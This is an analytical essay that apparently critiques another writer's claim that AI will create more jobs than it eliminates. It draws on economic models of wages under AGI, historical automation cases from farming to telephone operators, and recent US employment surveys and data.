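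But people also need things that AI cannot copy, such as land in a city. If rent stays at $1,500 a month, the teacher can pay it with 15 hours of work at $100 an hour. At $2 an hour she needs 750 hours, more than there are in a 30-day month. AI could bring rents down by making construction cheaper, but it cannot make more land near the center of Boston. Korinek and Suh find the same problem when they add to their model a resource in fixed supply that accounts for 10% of production. Wages peak after about 10 years and eventually fall to the return on capital, even though there are always tasks that only people can do.

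### When computing power is scarce

Pascual Restrepo, the Yale economist who developed the displacement model with Acemoglu, has worked out what happens to pay if AI can do everything but computing power remains limited. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that a worker's pay is tied to the computing power that her work saves:

wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

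If replacing an accountant takes 5 units of computing power, and each unit could produce $8 an hour in medical research, her work is worth $40 an hour. If the only other use of each unit produced 40 cents an hour, her work would be worth $2 an hour. People whose jobs would take enormous amounts of computing power to replace could therefore earn a good living even after AGI arrives.

Computing could be scarce at first. Restrepo puts the world's capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, using a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those figures, all the world's computers together could have imitated between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The real limit is probably much higher, because the world has added many chips since 2023 and AI does not have to imitate a whole brain to write a memo. But a company with the software for AGI still could not immediately replace a hundred million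 workers.

However, high prices for computing encourage companies to build more capacity. Korinek and Suh expect the unusually high returns on computing to last only until there is enough of it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) think that could take a long time because improvements in chips have slowed. *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, cites an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision systems at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate covers only computer vision, and developers of general-purpose models can spread their costs over far more customers.

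In Restrepo's model, pay stops growing with the economy once AI does all the work that growth requires. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing power. If machines supply another 100, workers receive half of national income. If machines supply 900, workers receive 10%, and if they supply 9,900, workers receive 1%. Workers need not be any poorer in the last case than in the first, but almost all the growth has gone to whoever owns the machines. The labor share, which is the workers' part of national income, tends toward zero in this model.

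Comparative advantage does not prevent this. Amodei has described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Restrepo explains why that country would not specialize in some kinds of work and leave the rest to people. If AI did only half of the essential work, its half would keep expanding while the human half stayed the same size and held back the whole economy. It would then be worth using some computing power on the human half too. A large enough AI "country" produces both kinds of goods and sets the price of each, as the $2 machine set the price of lessons.

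Restrepo is more optimistic about total pay. He uses a thought experiment to prove that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. If workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they could earn their old wages there. If a competitive economy keeps them outside the zone, they must be producing at least that much outside it.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks AI would help expand the supply of both. He also compares the AGI economy with one in which computers do no work, whereas people today already earn more because machines help them. Thompson and colleagues doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. Korinek and Suh's model supports this doubt, because the wage of 0.5 after the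 collapse is the same as the wage in an economy without automation. Workers could therefore lose everything machines had added to their pay, and Restrepo's result would still hold.

Wages could also drop suddenly on the way to AGI. They change gradually if the limiting factor is computing power, as companies add capacity, but if it is software, a new model can take over a task overnight on computers that companies already have. Restrepo shows that when AI learns the last task in which a worker's skill was scarce, her pay drops immediately to what it costs to replace her.

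### Is AI more like a worker or a machine?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also rejects the lump-of-labor fallacy, as a premise of his own argument. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* starts from two principles with a lot of historical evidence behind them. When the number of workers grows, people eventually find productive things for the newcomers to do, so labor keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, makers learn to produce it more cheaply, so its price falls.

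AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product. If the first principle holds, each additional AI worker stays valuable, so companies have a reason to make more. If the second holds, each one costs less to make than the one before. Byrnes argues that if both hold, the market would have no stable price. Companies would keep building AI workers that earned more than they cost, and those workers would help build still more. He expects the economy to grow far faster than it ever has.

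His argument also shows why immigration is a poor guide to AGI. Immigrants arrive in limited numbers, have to pay for food and rent, and spend most of their wages where they live. An AI worker needs only electricity and hardware, and can be copied in minutes if there are chips to run it on. Its earnings go to its owner, who may spend them on more AI workers. Such an economy would have plenty of new work, as George predicts, but people would have to compete for it with AI workers that cost $2 an hour to run.

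One commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that both principles could hold at once, because wages are high or low only relative to the prices of other goods. Human labor could become cheap compared with land while still buying many more manufactured goods than it does today. This is a fair point about Byrnes's wording, but the teacher still couldn't pay the rent.

Restrepo's model supports a stronger reply about growth, because output in it grows only as fast as computing power allows, even when AI also does scientific research. If ideas become harder to find at a rate β, output grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as computing power. With β equal to 2 and computing power growing by 20% a year, output would grow by 30% a year, an extraordinary rate, but not one that keeps accelerating. However, Restrepo treats the growth of computing power as given, and Byrnes's point is that AI could speed that up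 too. Korinek and Suh do get runaway growth when they let AI automate research in an economy that can keep adding capital. Wages rise with output in that scenario, their most hopeful for workers, but they expect shortages of fixed resources to end it eventually.

### Work that customers want people to do

Instead of citing the lump-of-labor fallacy, George could make the stronger argument that some customers care who does the work. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, and people still watch humans play. Thompson and colleagues make the same point about athletes, since a machine that outran every sprinter would not replace them. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and include priests, judges and lawmakers, whom society may prefer to be human even when a machine could do the job as well.

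This kind of demand could support many people. Suppose the economy produces 100 today, workers receive 60 of it, and AI then raises output to 1,000. If people spend 20% of their income on services that only other people can provide, workers earn 200 in total, more than three times as much as before. Even at 6%, workers would still earn 60. Korinek and Suh similarly find that if society reserves 10% of tasks for people, labor stays scarce as long as there are more than 9 units of capital per worker, which a growing economy could reach.

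These calculations work only if a machine cannot serve as a substitute at any price. Restrepo doubts this is true of most work. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch, and presumably few would. Korinek and Suh add that society may stop tolerating human judges if AI judges prove much fairer, and that robots might one day be hard to tell apart from people. The preference for humans is more secure in sport, but very few people earn a living from sport or chess. The preference would have to extend to ordinary work such as teaching, nursing and waiting tables, and George offers no evidence of how much people will pay to have a human do it.

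People may also keep some jobs because automating those jobs is not worthwhile. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottleneck work, while hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary. An economy with limited computing power might use it for fusion research and leave hotel work to people. Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, although Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be.

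It is a real possibility, and it would make George right that there will be jobs. But it would bring steady work rather than rising pay. In Restrepo's model, employers leave such jobs to people because their wages are lower than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. If hotel receptionists' wages rose above that cost, hotels would have a reason to automate the front desk.

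## What earlier waves of automation did to workers

George relies on history as much as on economic theory. His main precedents are farming, electricity, spreadsheets and travel agents, and for each he asks whether the economy as a whole still had enough jobs afterwards. That is a fair test of his claim about permanent unemployment, but it leaves out what happened to the people who lost their jobs, what they earned later and how long the adjustment took.

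### Farming

George's farming figures are sound. About a third of American workers farmed around 1910 and about 2% did by 2017, while total employment roughly quadrupled. Farm output almost tripled, although that figure covers only the years since 1948. People buy little more food when it gets cheaper, so the labor that farms no longer needed went to other industries, as he says.

The change took more than a century, which made it much easier to bear. A fall from 33% to 2% over 107 years is a decline of about 2.6% a year. If a career lasts forty years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, so an occupation can shrink at nearly that rate without layoffs if young people take other work. Many did. The economists Tommaso Porzio, Federico Rossi and Gabriella Santangelo estimated in 2022 that new generations entering the labor market accounted for nearly half of the worldwide decline in farm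 employment during the twentieth century. By comparison, Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years implies a decline of about 13% a year.

The pace of change on American farms was also very uneven. Between 1940 and 1970 the farm population fell from about 30 million to under 10 million, or nearly 4% a year. Machines took over almost all of the cotton harvest between the late 1940s and the late 1960s. The sharecroppers and hired pickers they replaced, many of them Black, often lost their homes along with their work. Those who reached northern factories usually earned more than they had on farms, but older people who stayed in the cotton counties had few other jobs available. George covers all this in half a sentence, saying that technology "upended the career prospects for the median farmhand".

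### Electricity and the fifteen-hour week

George says that 5% of American factories used electricity to power their machines at the turn of the century, and that electricity supplied almost 80% of manufacturing power by 1930. The second figure is right. For the first, he slightly misreads the usual estimate, which is that electric motors supplied about 5% of the *power* that drove factory machinery in 1899, but the mistake does not affect his argument.

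Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but the large gains in factory productivity came only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the way factories adopted electricity. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. They gained much more once they had put up new buildings, given each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work.

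Output per worker in manufacturing then grew by about 5% a year, but the number of factory workers hardly changed, at about 10.7 million in 1919 and 1929. George is right that higher productivity brought more manufacturing, but it did not bring more manufacturing jobs in that decade. The car industry, which he mentions, was an exception, as Bessen's high elasticities for early motor vehicles would suggest. Most of the new jobs were in shops, offices and other services. Factory workers' real pay rose during the 1920s. We can't tell from these totals what became of the men who had tended the steam engines and belts, and the Depression makes it hard to judge how they would have fared after 1929.

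In 1930, just as factories were completing this change, Keynes predicted a 15-hour work week. He also predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise between four and eight times within a century, and American output per person has already risen five or six times. He was roughly right about wealth, but people have taken far less of it as free time than he expected.

Earlier waves of automation did take some of the work people did. American factory workers worked nearly 60 hours a week in 1900 and about 40 by the middle of the century, and the average private-sector job now takes about 34. Because people work shorter weeks, the number of people employed overstates how much human work the economy has kept.

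Keynes did not commit the lump-of-labor fallacy. He defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it, and he called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment". George's more careful opponents make a similar argument today, though some of them doubt that the problem would be temporary. Keynes also anticipated George's objection that wants have no limit. He accepted that the desire to be better off than other people might be limitless, and expected only more basic needs to be fully met.

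### Spreadsheets

George asks whether the spreadsheet programs VisiCalc and Excel doomed bookkeepers and answers "Emphatically, no". He writes that such software "led to an explosion of bookkeepers", but the caption to his next chart contradicts this, reporting a loss of about 1 million bookkeepers and a gain of about 1.5 million financial analysts. The caption is right that the number of bookkeepers fell.

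The size of the loss is harder to confirm, because George names no source for either number. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks at 1.73 million in 2016 and about 1.6 million in 2024. If a million such jobs have gone, there must once have been about 2.6 million. But a comparison that commentators often repeat, credited to Morgan Stanley and the bureau's data, gives only 2 million bookkeepers in 1987 and 1.5 million in 2000.

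In the same comparison, the number of financial managers and analysts rises from 600,000 to 1.5 million, so George's 1.5 million is the final total there and the gain is 900,000. He may have used another data series with an earlier starting date or a wider definition of "analyst", but readers of the essay can't tell.

Even the smaller numbers support his broader point that finance gained more jobs than bookkeeping lost, but they do not show that bookkeepers got the new jobs. Financial analysts earn about twice as much as bookkeepers and usually need a degree. Many bookkeepers never went to college, and the new jobs are little use to those who cannot qualify for them.

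The number of bookkeepers fell from 2 million in 1987 to 1.6 million in 2024, or about 0.6% a year. That is far slower than the rate at which people retire, so most bookkeepers could have kept their jobs for as long as they wanted. Spreadsheets are a reassuring precedent for AI only if AI displaces workers about as slowly.

### Travel agents

George takes the example of travel agents from Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe. Travel agency payrolls are about half what they were in 2000. Average weekly earnings at the agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. George concludes that the agents who left found work elsewhere and those who stayed are "doing better than ever".

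Travel agency payrolls roughly halved, and most of the fall came early. The Hustle's *Travel agents are back in business* says the number of American agents fell by nearly 50% between 2000 and 2012, and Fortune (2016) put it at about half its 2000 level. Halving in twelve years means falling by more than 5% a year, twice the rate of retirement, so many agents, unlike bookkeepers, must have had to leave in the middle of their careers.

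Besides the internet, the terrorist attacks of 2001 hurt travel agencies by sharply reducing air travel, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity growth in travel agencies* (2004). Agencies' output fell by 13.1% that year, and staff hours fell by 7.0%. In 2002 output barely changed, but hours fell by another 13.2%. Agencies cut nearly a fifth of staff hours over the two years, mostly after output had levelled off. The slump may have pushed them to make cuts that online booking had already made possible.

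As evidence that former travel agents found other work, George notes that about the same share of Americans have jobs as in 2000, after adjusting for age. But travel agents were so small a part of the workforce that all of them could have stayed unemployed without visibly changing that share. Finding out what happened to them would require tracking individual agents, and George cites no study that did this.

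Travel agents' average pay did rise relative to the national average, but that could have happened without anyone getting a raise. Suppose the average worker nationally earns $1,000 a week, and an agency has five agents who earn $750 and five who earn $990. The agency's average is $870, or 87% of the national figure. If it dismisses the five lower-paid agents, its average rises to $990, or 99%, though nobody earns more than before. Online agencies could have had a similar effect by employing fewer people at local counters and more programmers. Some agents probably did earn more by specializing in complicated trips, but we can't tell how many from the average.

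The Hustle reports that the number of travel agents on the networking site LinkedIn rose by 63% between 2024 and 2025. That is hard to reconcile with payrolls still at half their old level, unless many of the newcomers work for themselves or sell trips as a sideline. This revival comes too late for most of the people who lost their jobs around 2001, more than twenty years ago.

### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

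George's claim that most new jobs created since 1940 did not exist in 1940 resembles a finding by the MIT economist David Autor and his colleagues. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin et al., 2022) estimated that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles introduced after 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The Census Bureau keeps an index of tens of thousands of job titles, which its staff use to classify the jobs people write on their forms. The staff add a title when enough people report it. Autor and colleagues found new titles by comparing successive editions of the index. They could not see how many people held each title, so they assumed that the workers in an occupation were spread evenly across its titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5% of its workers as doing new work.

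Many of these titles are less novel than George's example of cloud migration. "Technician, fingernail", added to the index in 2000, and "Solar photovoltaic electrician", added in 2018, both describe specialists within older trades. An electrician who learns to install solar panels does new work in a useful sense, but she does not have to start over in an unfamiliar industry.

The 60% figure is also probably too high. A follow-up paper, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), used confidential survey answers in which workers described their own jobs. It found that 18.3% of workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, while the older method would have given about one in three. Part of the gap exists because a new title takes years to attract workers, so the error is likely to be smaller for titles from the 1940s and 1950s. The follow-up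 also set a strict standard for matching an answer to a new title. George can still say that new kinds of work have employed tens of millions of people, but "the majority" rests on a method that its inventors have since improved.

The follow-up finds that workers under 30 are the most likely to have new work and those aged 55 to 64 the least. More educated workers are also more likely to have it, even within the same occupation. New work pays about 2% more than existing work for similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium is nearly 4% when the job is linked to new technology and about 1% when it is not. It has disappeared for job titles introduced in the 1970s.

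New work has also become worse for people without a college degree. In 1950, much of it was in factories and offices and paid around the middle of the scale. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* explains that these workers have recently been more likely to find new work in health and personal services, which tend to pay less. Even if many new occupations appeared, a laid-off clerk of 58 could still fail to get a good job in one of them.

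Autor and colleagues also used the text of patents to classify inventions. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, and as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers in the occupation perform. Employment grew in occupations with more augmentation and shrank in those with more automation. Their results suggest that automation's damage to demand for labor has grown in the past four decades while augmentation's benefit has not. The published version, *New Frontiers* (2024), retains this finding. The researchers warn that their measures are too coarse to settle the matter. Still, the result is awkward for George, because the research behind his best statistic about new jobs also suggests that the balance was getting worse before ChatGPT existed.

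Public spending, as well as technology, can help create the new kinds of jobs that George expects as AI lowers the cost of thinking. In 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties where the government had built large war plants in the 1940s than in similar counties. That effect was modest, since the national share was 7.2%.

### Telephone operators

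Telephone operators are the best-documented case of sudden automation. George does not mention them, but their case partly supports him. In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were operators, and AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer of women. Dial telephones let callers connect calls themselves. After two or three years of preparation, a city could be switched to dial in a few minutes.

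*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the fact that similar cities switched to dial telephone service at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. The paper compares 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

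They then used genealogists' online family trees to trace more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, because women who changed their names at marriage are otherwise hard to follow. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood. Operators over 25 whose city switched were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job ten years later. Operators of all ages who kept working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

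A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 women who had lost their jobs. A year after the job losses, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them and 33 had found work in other industries. The other 27, about a third, had done neither. Many of those who found work had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

Within about a decade of the switch, young women coming of age in the city were as likely to have jobs as before, though many of the former operators had not recovered. Young women's employment recovered mostly because more of them became typists and secretaries or worked in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages in these occupations fell, although wage data from the period are thin.

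This recovery seems to have happened because other employers found uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, such as doctors' offices that took on stenographers. This differs from the process George describes, because customers had almost nothing extra to spend. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after installing dial equipment, and dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. The recovery is still encouraging for George's conclusion, because it suggests that new jobs can appear even without large price cuts.

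In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, however, employment among young women fell after the switch. That is a worrying precedent if, as Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects, companies make many of their AI layoffs during a recession, when other employers are least likely to be hiring. The switch also took away only one occupation, which accounted for about 2% of young women's jobs in these cities, while similar office jobs were growing. AI is also putting pressure on many of the similar jobs that displaced workers could move into.

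The story also supports the view that AI will spread slowly. Inventors had working automatic exchanges in the 1890s, but only 32% of the Bell system's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last ones got them in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay partly to how many other activities depended on the operators. AT&T had to adapt the rest of its business before it could automate one narrow task. But although the change took decades nationwide, the women at the switchboard in any one city lost their work overnight.

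### Handloom weavers and slow wage growth in Britain

The British handloom weavers, whom Tawil mentions as an example of a trade ruined by technology, at first benefited from automation. In the late eighteenth century, new spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful. Weavers were needed to turn it into cloth, so they were in great demand and earned well. Automating one step had made workers at the next step more valuable, as George predicts.

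Automation then reached weaving. A cotton handloom weaver who earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1805 could expect less than half of that by the early 1820s. Wages fell at first mainly because weaving was easy to learn and too many people had taken it up during the good years. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, but by 1833 it had about 100,000, which kept wages from recovering. The number of cotton handloom weavers fell from roughly 240,000 in the 1820s to only a few thousand by 1860.

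Cloth production grew enormously throughout, and the mills hired many thousands of people, often women and teenagers. The weavers suffered despite strong demand for cloth because the new looms made the same cloth more cheaply, and many kept weaving for less and less instead of leaving the trade. A man who started at 20 in 1805 could have seen his pay fall over his whole working life without ever being counted as unemployed.

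Pay was disappointing outside weaving too. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in 1845. Profits took a growing share of national income. But between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%.

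Other historians dispute the size of the pause. Gregory Clark's estimates of wages and prices show workers doing better in the early decades. Long wars, expensive food and a rapidly growing population also held wages down, so machinery was not the only cause. But if Allen is even roughly right, productivity and pay can diverge for longer than a working life in an economy with plenty of jobs. George's prediction that labor becomes more valuable eventually came true in Britain, though a mill worker born in 1790 would probably have died before seeing much of the gain.

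### What happened to working horses

Autor and colleagues quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who warned in 1983 that humans would lose their importance in production in the same way that the role of horses was "first diminished and then eliminated by the introduction of tractors".

The number of horses and mules in the United States rose throughout the railway age. Trains replaced horses on long routes, but goods and passengers still had to reach the station, so more rail traffic meant more work for horses. An observer in 1900 could have concluded from seventy years of steam power that engines created work for horses. The number of horses and mules peaked at about 26 million in the 1910s. By 1960, cars, trucks and tractors had taken over the short trips and the plowing, and about 3 million animals were left.

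People still had goods to transport and fields to plow, but they no longer needed horses to do it. Horses may have kept a comparative advantage at some tasks, but this did not help them once their work was worth less than their feed. The comparison therefore shows that growing demand does not necessarily preserve work for whoever used to do it. It also shows that a long record of machines creating work for a group can end when machines become able to do the tasks that the group had kept.

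The comparison with horses fails as a forecast for people, mainly because a horse has little to offer except muscle. Unlike a horse, a farmhand could learn to build cars or sell insurance. This is the best reason to think that the history of human workers is a better guide to their future than the history of horses. But the ability to learn new work protects people only while there is work that machines cannot do as cheaply, and Amodei and Korinek question whether such work will remain.

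People differ from horses in other ways too. Horses did not buy anything, so no business lost customers when they disappeared. Owners decided how many horses to breed and when to slaughter them. People vote, and they can own shares in the machines that replace them. Some customers will also want a human to serve them, which would keep some jobs. But votes and shares mostly protect incomes, so a society could use them to make everyone comfortable and still have few jobs.

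### What the record can support

Total employment recovered after each of these changes, even though farm families, travel agents and telephone operators lost a large share of their jobs. George is right to insist on this, and it is strong evidence against the view that automation as such causes permanent unemployment. Individual workers often did badly, though, and those who fared worst had usually spent years in the trade that disappeared.

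The recoveries also support Amodei's point that each earlier machine left people with other abilities to sell. People moved into work that the new machine could not do, and usually no other machine could do it either. Farm workers displaced by tractors went to factories and shops, where they assembled cars and served customers. After telephone exchanges were automated, young women became typists. Companies that used spreadsheets hired analysts to decide which figures mattered.

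Earlier technologies such as steam and electricity could not learn the jobs that replaced the ones they eliminated, so their history cannot show what happens when a technology can. AI still fails at many ordinary jobs, so the old pattern remains a reasonable guide to the next few years. How much longer it applies depends on how much work AI leaves to people, and past cases provide no evidence about that.

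## What has happened to total employment so far

In his section on recent employment data, "What does the current scoreboard show?", George claims that AI has made no measurable difference to total employment, and the studies he quotes support this. He also makes the much bolder claim that AI is "more job-maker than job-taker", relying mainly on construction work and advertisements for technology jobs.

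### The four studies

Two of George's four studies are surveys of executives. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked financial executives at American companies how AI had changed the number of people they employ. Yotzov and colleagues put a similar question to executives in four countries. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses answers to questions that the bureau added to its regular business survey. The fourth study, a tracker by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, uses data on workers' occupations instead of company surveys.

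| Study | Evidence | Date | Effect on jobs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baslandze and colleagues | 748 American executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | Essentially none in 2025 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia | November 2025 to January 2026 | None at more than 90% of firms over three years |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Census Bureau survey of American businesses | November 2025 to January 2026 | Increases at 2.3% of AI-using firms, decreases at 2.0% |
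| Yale Budget Lab | Government data on workers | Published 16 April 2026 | Mostly stability |

George reports these results fairly, but the four studies are less independent than they appear in his list. All three business surveys took place in the same three months, and Brent Meyer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, worked on both surveys of executives.

Surveys of executives can help separate AI's effect on a company's employment from the effects of interest rates, sales and other factors, which is hard for an outsider to do. An executive may know, for example, that the company closed a data-entry team because of new software. But executives are less likely to notice the people they would have hired if AI did not exist, so these surveys probably miss some of the jobs that companies never created.

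The answers are also coarse. Yotzov and colleagues offered five options, from a cut of more than 5% to an increase of more than 5%, and assigned each a number to calculate averages. The average effect over the past three years was close to zero in each country: −0.09% in the United States, −0.14% in Britain, +0.07% in Germany and +0.32% in Australia. The share of American firms reporting no effect was 89%, slightly below the figure George quotes, which is an average across countries that German firms raised.

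The Census Bureau's figures are counts of firms, not jobs. If two firms each hire one person because of AI and a third lays off a hundred, twice as many firms have grown as have shrunk, but 98 jobs are gone. Weighting firms by size helps a little. By that measure, 3.7% of AI-using firms reported increases and 2.4% reported decreases, which mildly supports George's argument. But it still doesn't show how many people each firm hired or dismissed.

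The Yale tracker avoids these problems because it does not depend on what companies report. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, written by the researchers behind the original 2025 study, explains that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should fall. The researchers measured how much the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. If clerks went from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses from 5% to 7%, for example, the mix would have changed by 2 percentage points. They found that the actual mix had changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT's launch.

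This method also misses some changes. The mix of occupations would stay the same if every occupation shrank by 5%, or if law firms stopped hiring junior lawyers and hired as many senior ones instead. So the Budget Lab also compares AI use with employment and unemployment. Its 14 October update again found no connection, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). George's description of the Yale results, accurate in May, was still accurate in the fall.

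### What the executives expected next

George's main text covers only what the executives said about the past. In a footnote to the four-country survey, he adds that expectations are "still largely null, but skew more to the downside". This is correct but understates the skew. 63% of the firms expected AI to have no effect on their employment over the next three years and 26% expected cuts, which leaves about 11% expecting increases.

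On average, the executives predicted a 0.7% cut in jobs by 2028, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives predicted a 1.2% cut and British executives a 1.4% cut. The British forecast had worsened within a year, from 0.8% when the researchers asked the same question in early 2025. But American employees expected AI to raise employment at their companies by 0.5%. Executives' forecasts deserve more weight than employees' because executives decide how many people to hire, but they have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2028.

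The other survey of executives also contains a forecast of job losses, which George does not mention. Baslandze and colleagues calculated that AI would reduce American employment by about 0.4% in 2026, or 502,000 workers, with a 95% confidence interval of 78,000 to 925,000. A loss of 0.4% a year for three years would total 1.2%, the same loss that American executives predicted in the larger survey.

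The expected losses are concentrated in large companies, while smaller ones expect to grow slightly. Finance has the largest predicted cut, at 1.2% in one year. The executives expect routine clerical workers' share of their workforce to fall by 2.2 percentage points by 2028, and skilled technical workers' share to rise by 1.4 points. When they described which roles AI would replace or improve, they mentioned replacement about twice as often as improvement for office and administrative support. For management, they mentioned improvement about seven times as often as replacement.

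A loss of 502,000 jobs would be painful for the people involved, but small in an economy with nearly 160 million payroll jobs. The figure also excludes jobs that new companies will create, which existing companies cannot report, and executives were not asked to guess what customers would do with their savings. George's theory depends on both, so the forecast does not refute him. But a reader who sees only "no meaningful changes" would not know that the same executives expected half a million fewer jobs within the year.

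George also leaves out the Census Bureau paper's finding that firms were more likely to report cutting jobs because of AI if they used it in more business functions or invested more in adapting their operations to it. After accounting for this, the researchers found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for individual tasks. This fits the argument that losses come when companies reorganize around AI, rather than when employees start using a chatbot. It is only a correlation, and the firms with the broadest use of AI also performed better commercially. But if the pattern holds, the small effects at firms that now use AI lightly are a poor guide to what will happen when they use it more deeply.

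### The national figures up to December

The US labor market looked fairly healthy for most of the fall. PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026) reports that employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and that the government raised its estimates for August and September by a combined 84,000. The November report showed payrolls falling by 6,000, although unemployment was only 4.0%.

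The loss of 6,000 jobs is weak evidence for either side. The margin of error on one month's change in payrolls is more than 100,000, and first estimates can change a lot, as the revisions to August and September show. Employers added an average of about 80,000 jobs a month over October and November. The unemployment rate is better evidence for George. It has fallen from 4.2% in June, and a rise to 10% or 20% would not normally begin with a fall.

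But low unemployment can coexist with very weak hiring. The unemployment rate depends on how quickly people lose jobs and how quickly unemployed people find them. If we leave aside people who enter or leave the labor force, the rate settles at

unemployment rate = job-loss rate / (job-loss rate + job-finding rate)

The following table applies this formula to two imaginary economies, each with a labor force of 170 million.

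| | Busy labor market | Frozen labor market |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who become unemployed each month | 1.0% | 0.75% |
| Unemployed people who find work each month | 24% | 18% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Average time out of work | 4.2 months | 5.6 months |
| Unemployed people hired each month | 1.63 million | 1.22 million |

In the frozen economy, companies hire 400,000 fewer unemployed people every month, and people who lose their jobs take a third longer to find new ones. The unemployment rate is the same because fewer people lose their jobs. People looking for work would notice the difference, even if those with secure jobs might not.

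The unemployment rate can also fall when people stop looking for work. The government counts someone as unemployed only if she has looked for work recently or is waiting to be called back from a layoff. In a town with 96 employed people and 4 unemployed ones, the rate is 4%. If one of the four stops looking, it falls to about 3%, although nobody has found a job. Early retirement and slow immigration have a similar effect, because a labor force that barely grows needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. That is how payrolls could stall in November while unemployment stayed below 4.5%.

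Some evidence suggests that AI reduces employment by slowing hiring. British executives who expected AI to reduce employment at their firms told Yotzov and colleagues that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people take longer to find work, rather than because they lose jobs faster.

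### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the largest recent estimate of jobs that companies never created. It finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had followed its path from 2005 to 2019. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off. They're not being hired in the first place." White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

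The fall of 700,000 is the more reliable of the two numbers because it compares two actual counts. The 1.5 million figure assumes that office work would otherwise have kept growing at its 2005 to 2019 pace, which was not guaranteed. That period includes a severe recession and a ten-year recovery, and a different starting year would give a different shortfall.

The timing also makes AI an unlikely explanation for the start of the decline. White-collar employment began falling in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. That September, only 3.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Rising interest rates fit the timing much better. The Federal Reserve raised rates from nearly zero in March 2022 to about 5% by spring 2023, just as many companies were finding they had hired too many people during the pandemic. The researchers themselves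 mention both causes.

AI may still be part of the reason the jobs have not come back. A company that cut its marketing team in 2023 because borrowing was expensive might have rebuilt it by now if it had not decided that the remaining staff could manage with AI. The job numbers would look the same if the company were still worried about interest rates. National totals cannot separate the two explanations, which is why it matters how workers exposed to AI have fared compared with those who are not.

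The 4.4 million jobs added elsewhere matter as much to George's argument as the 700,000 office jobs lost. Total employment grew while office employment shrank, which is what he says should happen when technology changes an economy. The figures don't show whether money that AI saved customers paid for any of the new jobs, or whether former office workers took them.

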